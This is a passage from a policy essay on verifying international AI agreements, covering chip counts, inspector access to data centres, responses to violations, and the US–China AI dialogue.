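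Baker and colleagues accept that no agreement could hold back a given AI ability forever. They think verification should cover the most advanced models, so that governments can understand new dangers and prepare defences before those models' abilities spread. This is a good reply if the defences are ready by then. Governments could gain time by also limiting chip production, but this would seriously hurt everyone who uses chips for something else. Belfield concedes that better algorithms, or training spread over many sites, would greatly weaken the case for a regime based on chips.

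Fujimoto and Benz (2026), in *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks*, object to a close comparison between AI and arms control on other grounds. Private companies lead AI development, and the technology may change faster than diplomats can negotiate. No instrument can show that an AI model is dangerous, whereas arms inspectors could rely on physical measurements. Under the INF Treaty, for example, they measured neutrons to tell a banned missile from a permitted one.

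That last objection applies mainly to the half of the hypothetical agreement that covers safeguards. Inspectors could in principle check whether a developer gave notice of a large training run, because computing operations, chips and electricity can be measured. Evaluators would have to judge whether the safeguards worked, and they have no agreed measurements either.

### Using inspectors where the tools are missing

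Scher and Thiergart's main reply to the technical gaps is that giving inspectors access can often replace technology. Inspectors can count chips by hand if there is no technical way to prove where the chips are. They can also read the code a data centre is running if no processor can check it without revealing it.

The second kind of access would be much harder to get. Model weights and training code are among an AI developer's most valuable secrets, and inspections can reveal more than a state can safely accept. Counting chips reveals far less. Baker and colleagues note that the United States and the Soviet Union told each other where their nuclear bases were, so disclosing the location of data centres may be tolerable.

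An agreement that had to start soon would therefore probably rely on registers, chip counts, cameras, limits on data links, interviews and each side's own spies. These measures might well catch a careless company or a very large project at a declared site, but a government prepared to hide tens of thousands of older chips would have a much better chance of escaping detection.

States that detect a violation would still have to decide how to respond. For doubtful cases, Baker and colleagues propose first requesting clarification, then moving to a focused investigation, closer monitoring, a temporary shutdown of the suspect chips, and partial penalties. Belfield would let only states with approved regulation import the most advanced chips. That could be a strong incentive for a country that buys its chips abroad, but a weaker one for a country that makes its own or already can't buy the best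 ones. As with Iran, a state would also have little reason to comply if it could lose access anyway.

### What Washington and Beijing have agreed

After President Trump met President Xi Jinping in September 2026, the United States announced a channel for AI incidents and a dialogue on AI, with another exchange due by November, according to Reuters. These arrangements provide for talks but do not limit training, require anyone to declare chips or let inspectors into a data centre, so the two countries still have no commitments to verify.

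Either side could eventually use the channel to ask about an ambiguous sign, such as a large new building with an unexplained power supply. But so far, neither has promised to answer truthfully or to let the other check the answer.

The two governments could start testing methods before they agree on a limit. Harack and colleagues (2025) argue in *Verification for International AI Governance* that early research can make later agreements easier by reducing the cost of verification and the security worries about it. Little money had gone into such research by early 2025. Baker and colleagues found $4.1 million in grants in 2024 for research on tamper-proof processors and similar devices, and expected another $2–10 million for such hardware.

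In a cheaper first trial, each government could let a few of the other's inspectors count the chips in one ordinary commercial data centre, compare the serial numbers with sales records, and report how many chips they could not account for. Both sides would learn how accurate a count can be and what else the inspectors saw while counting.
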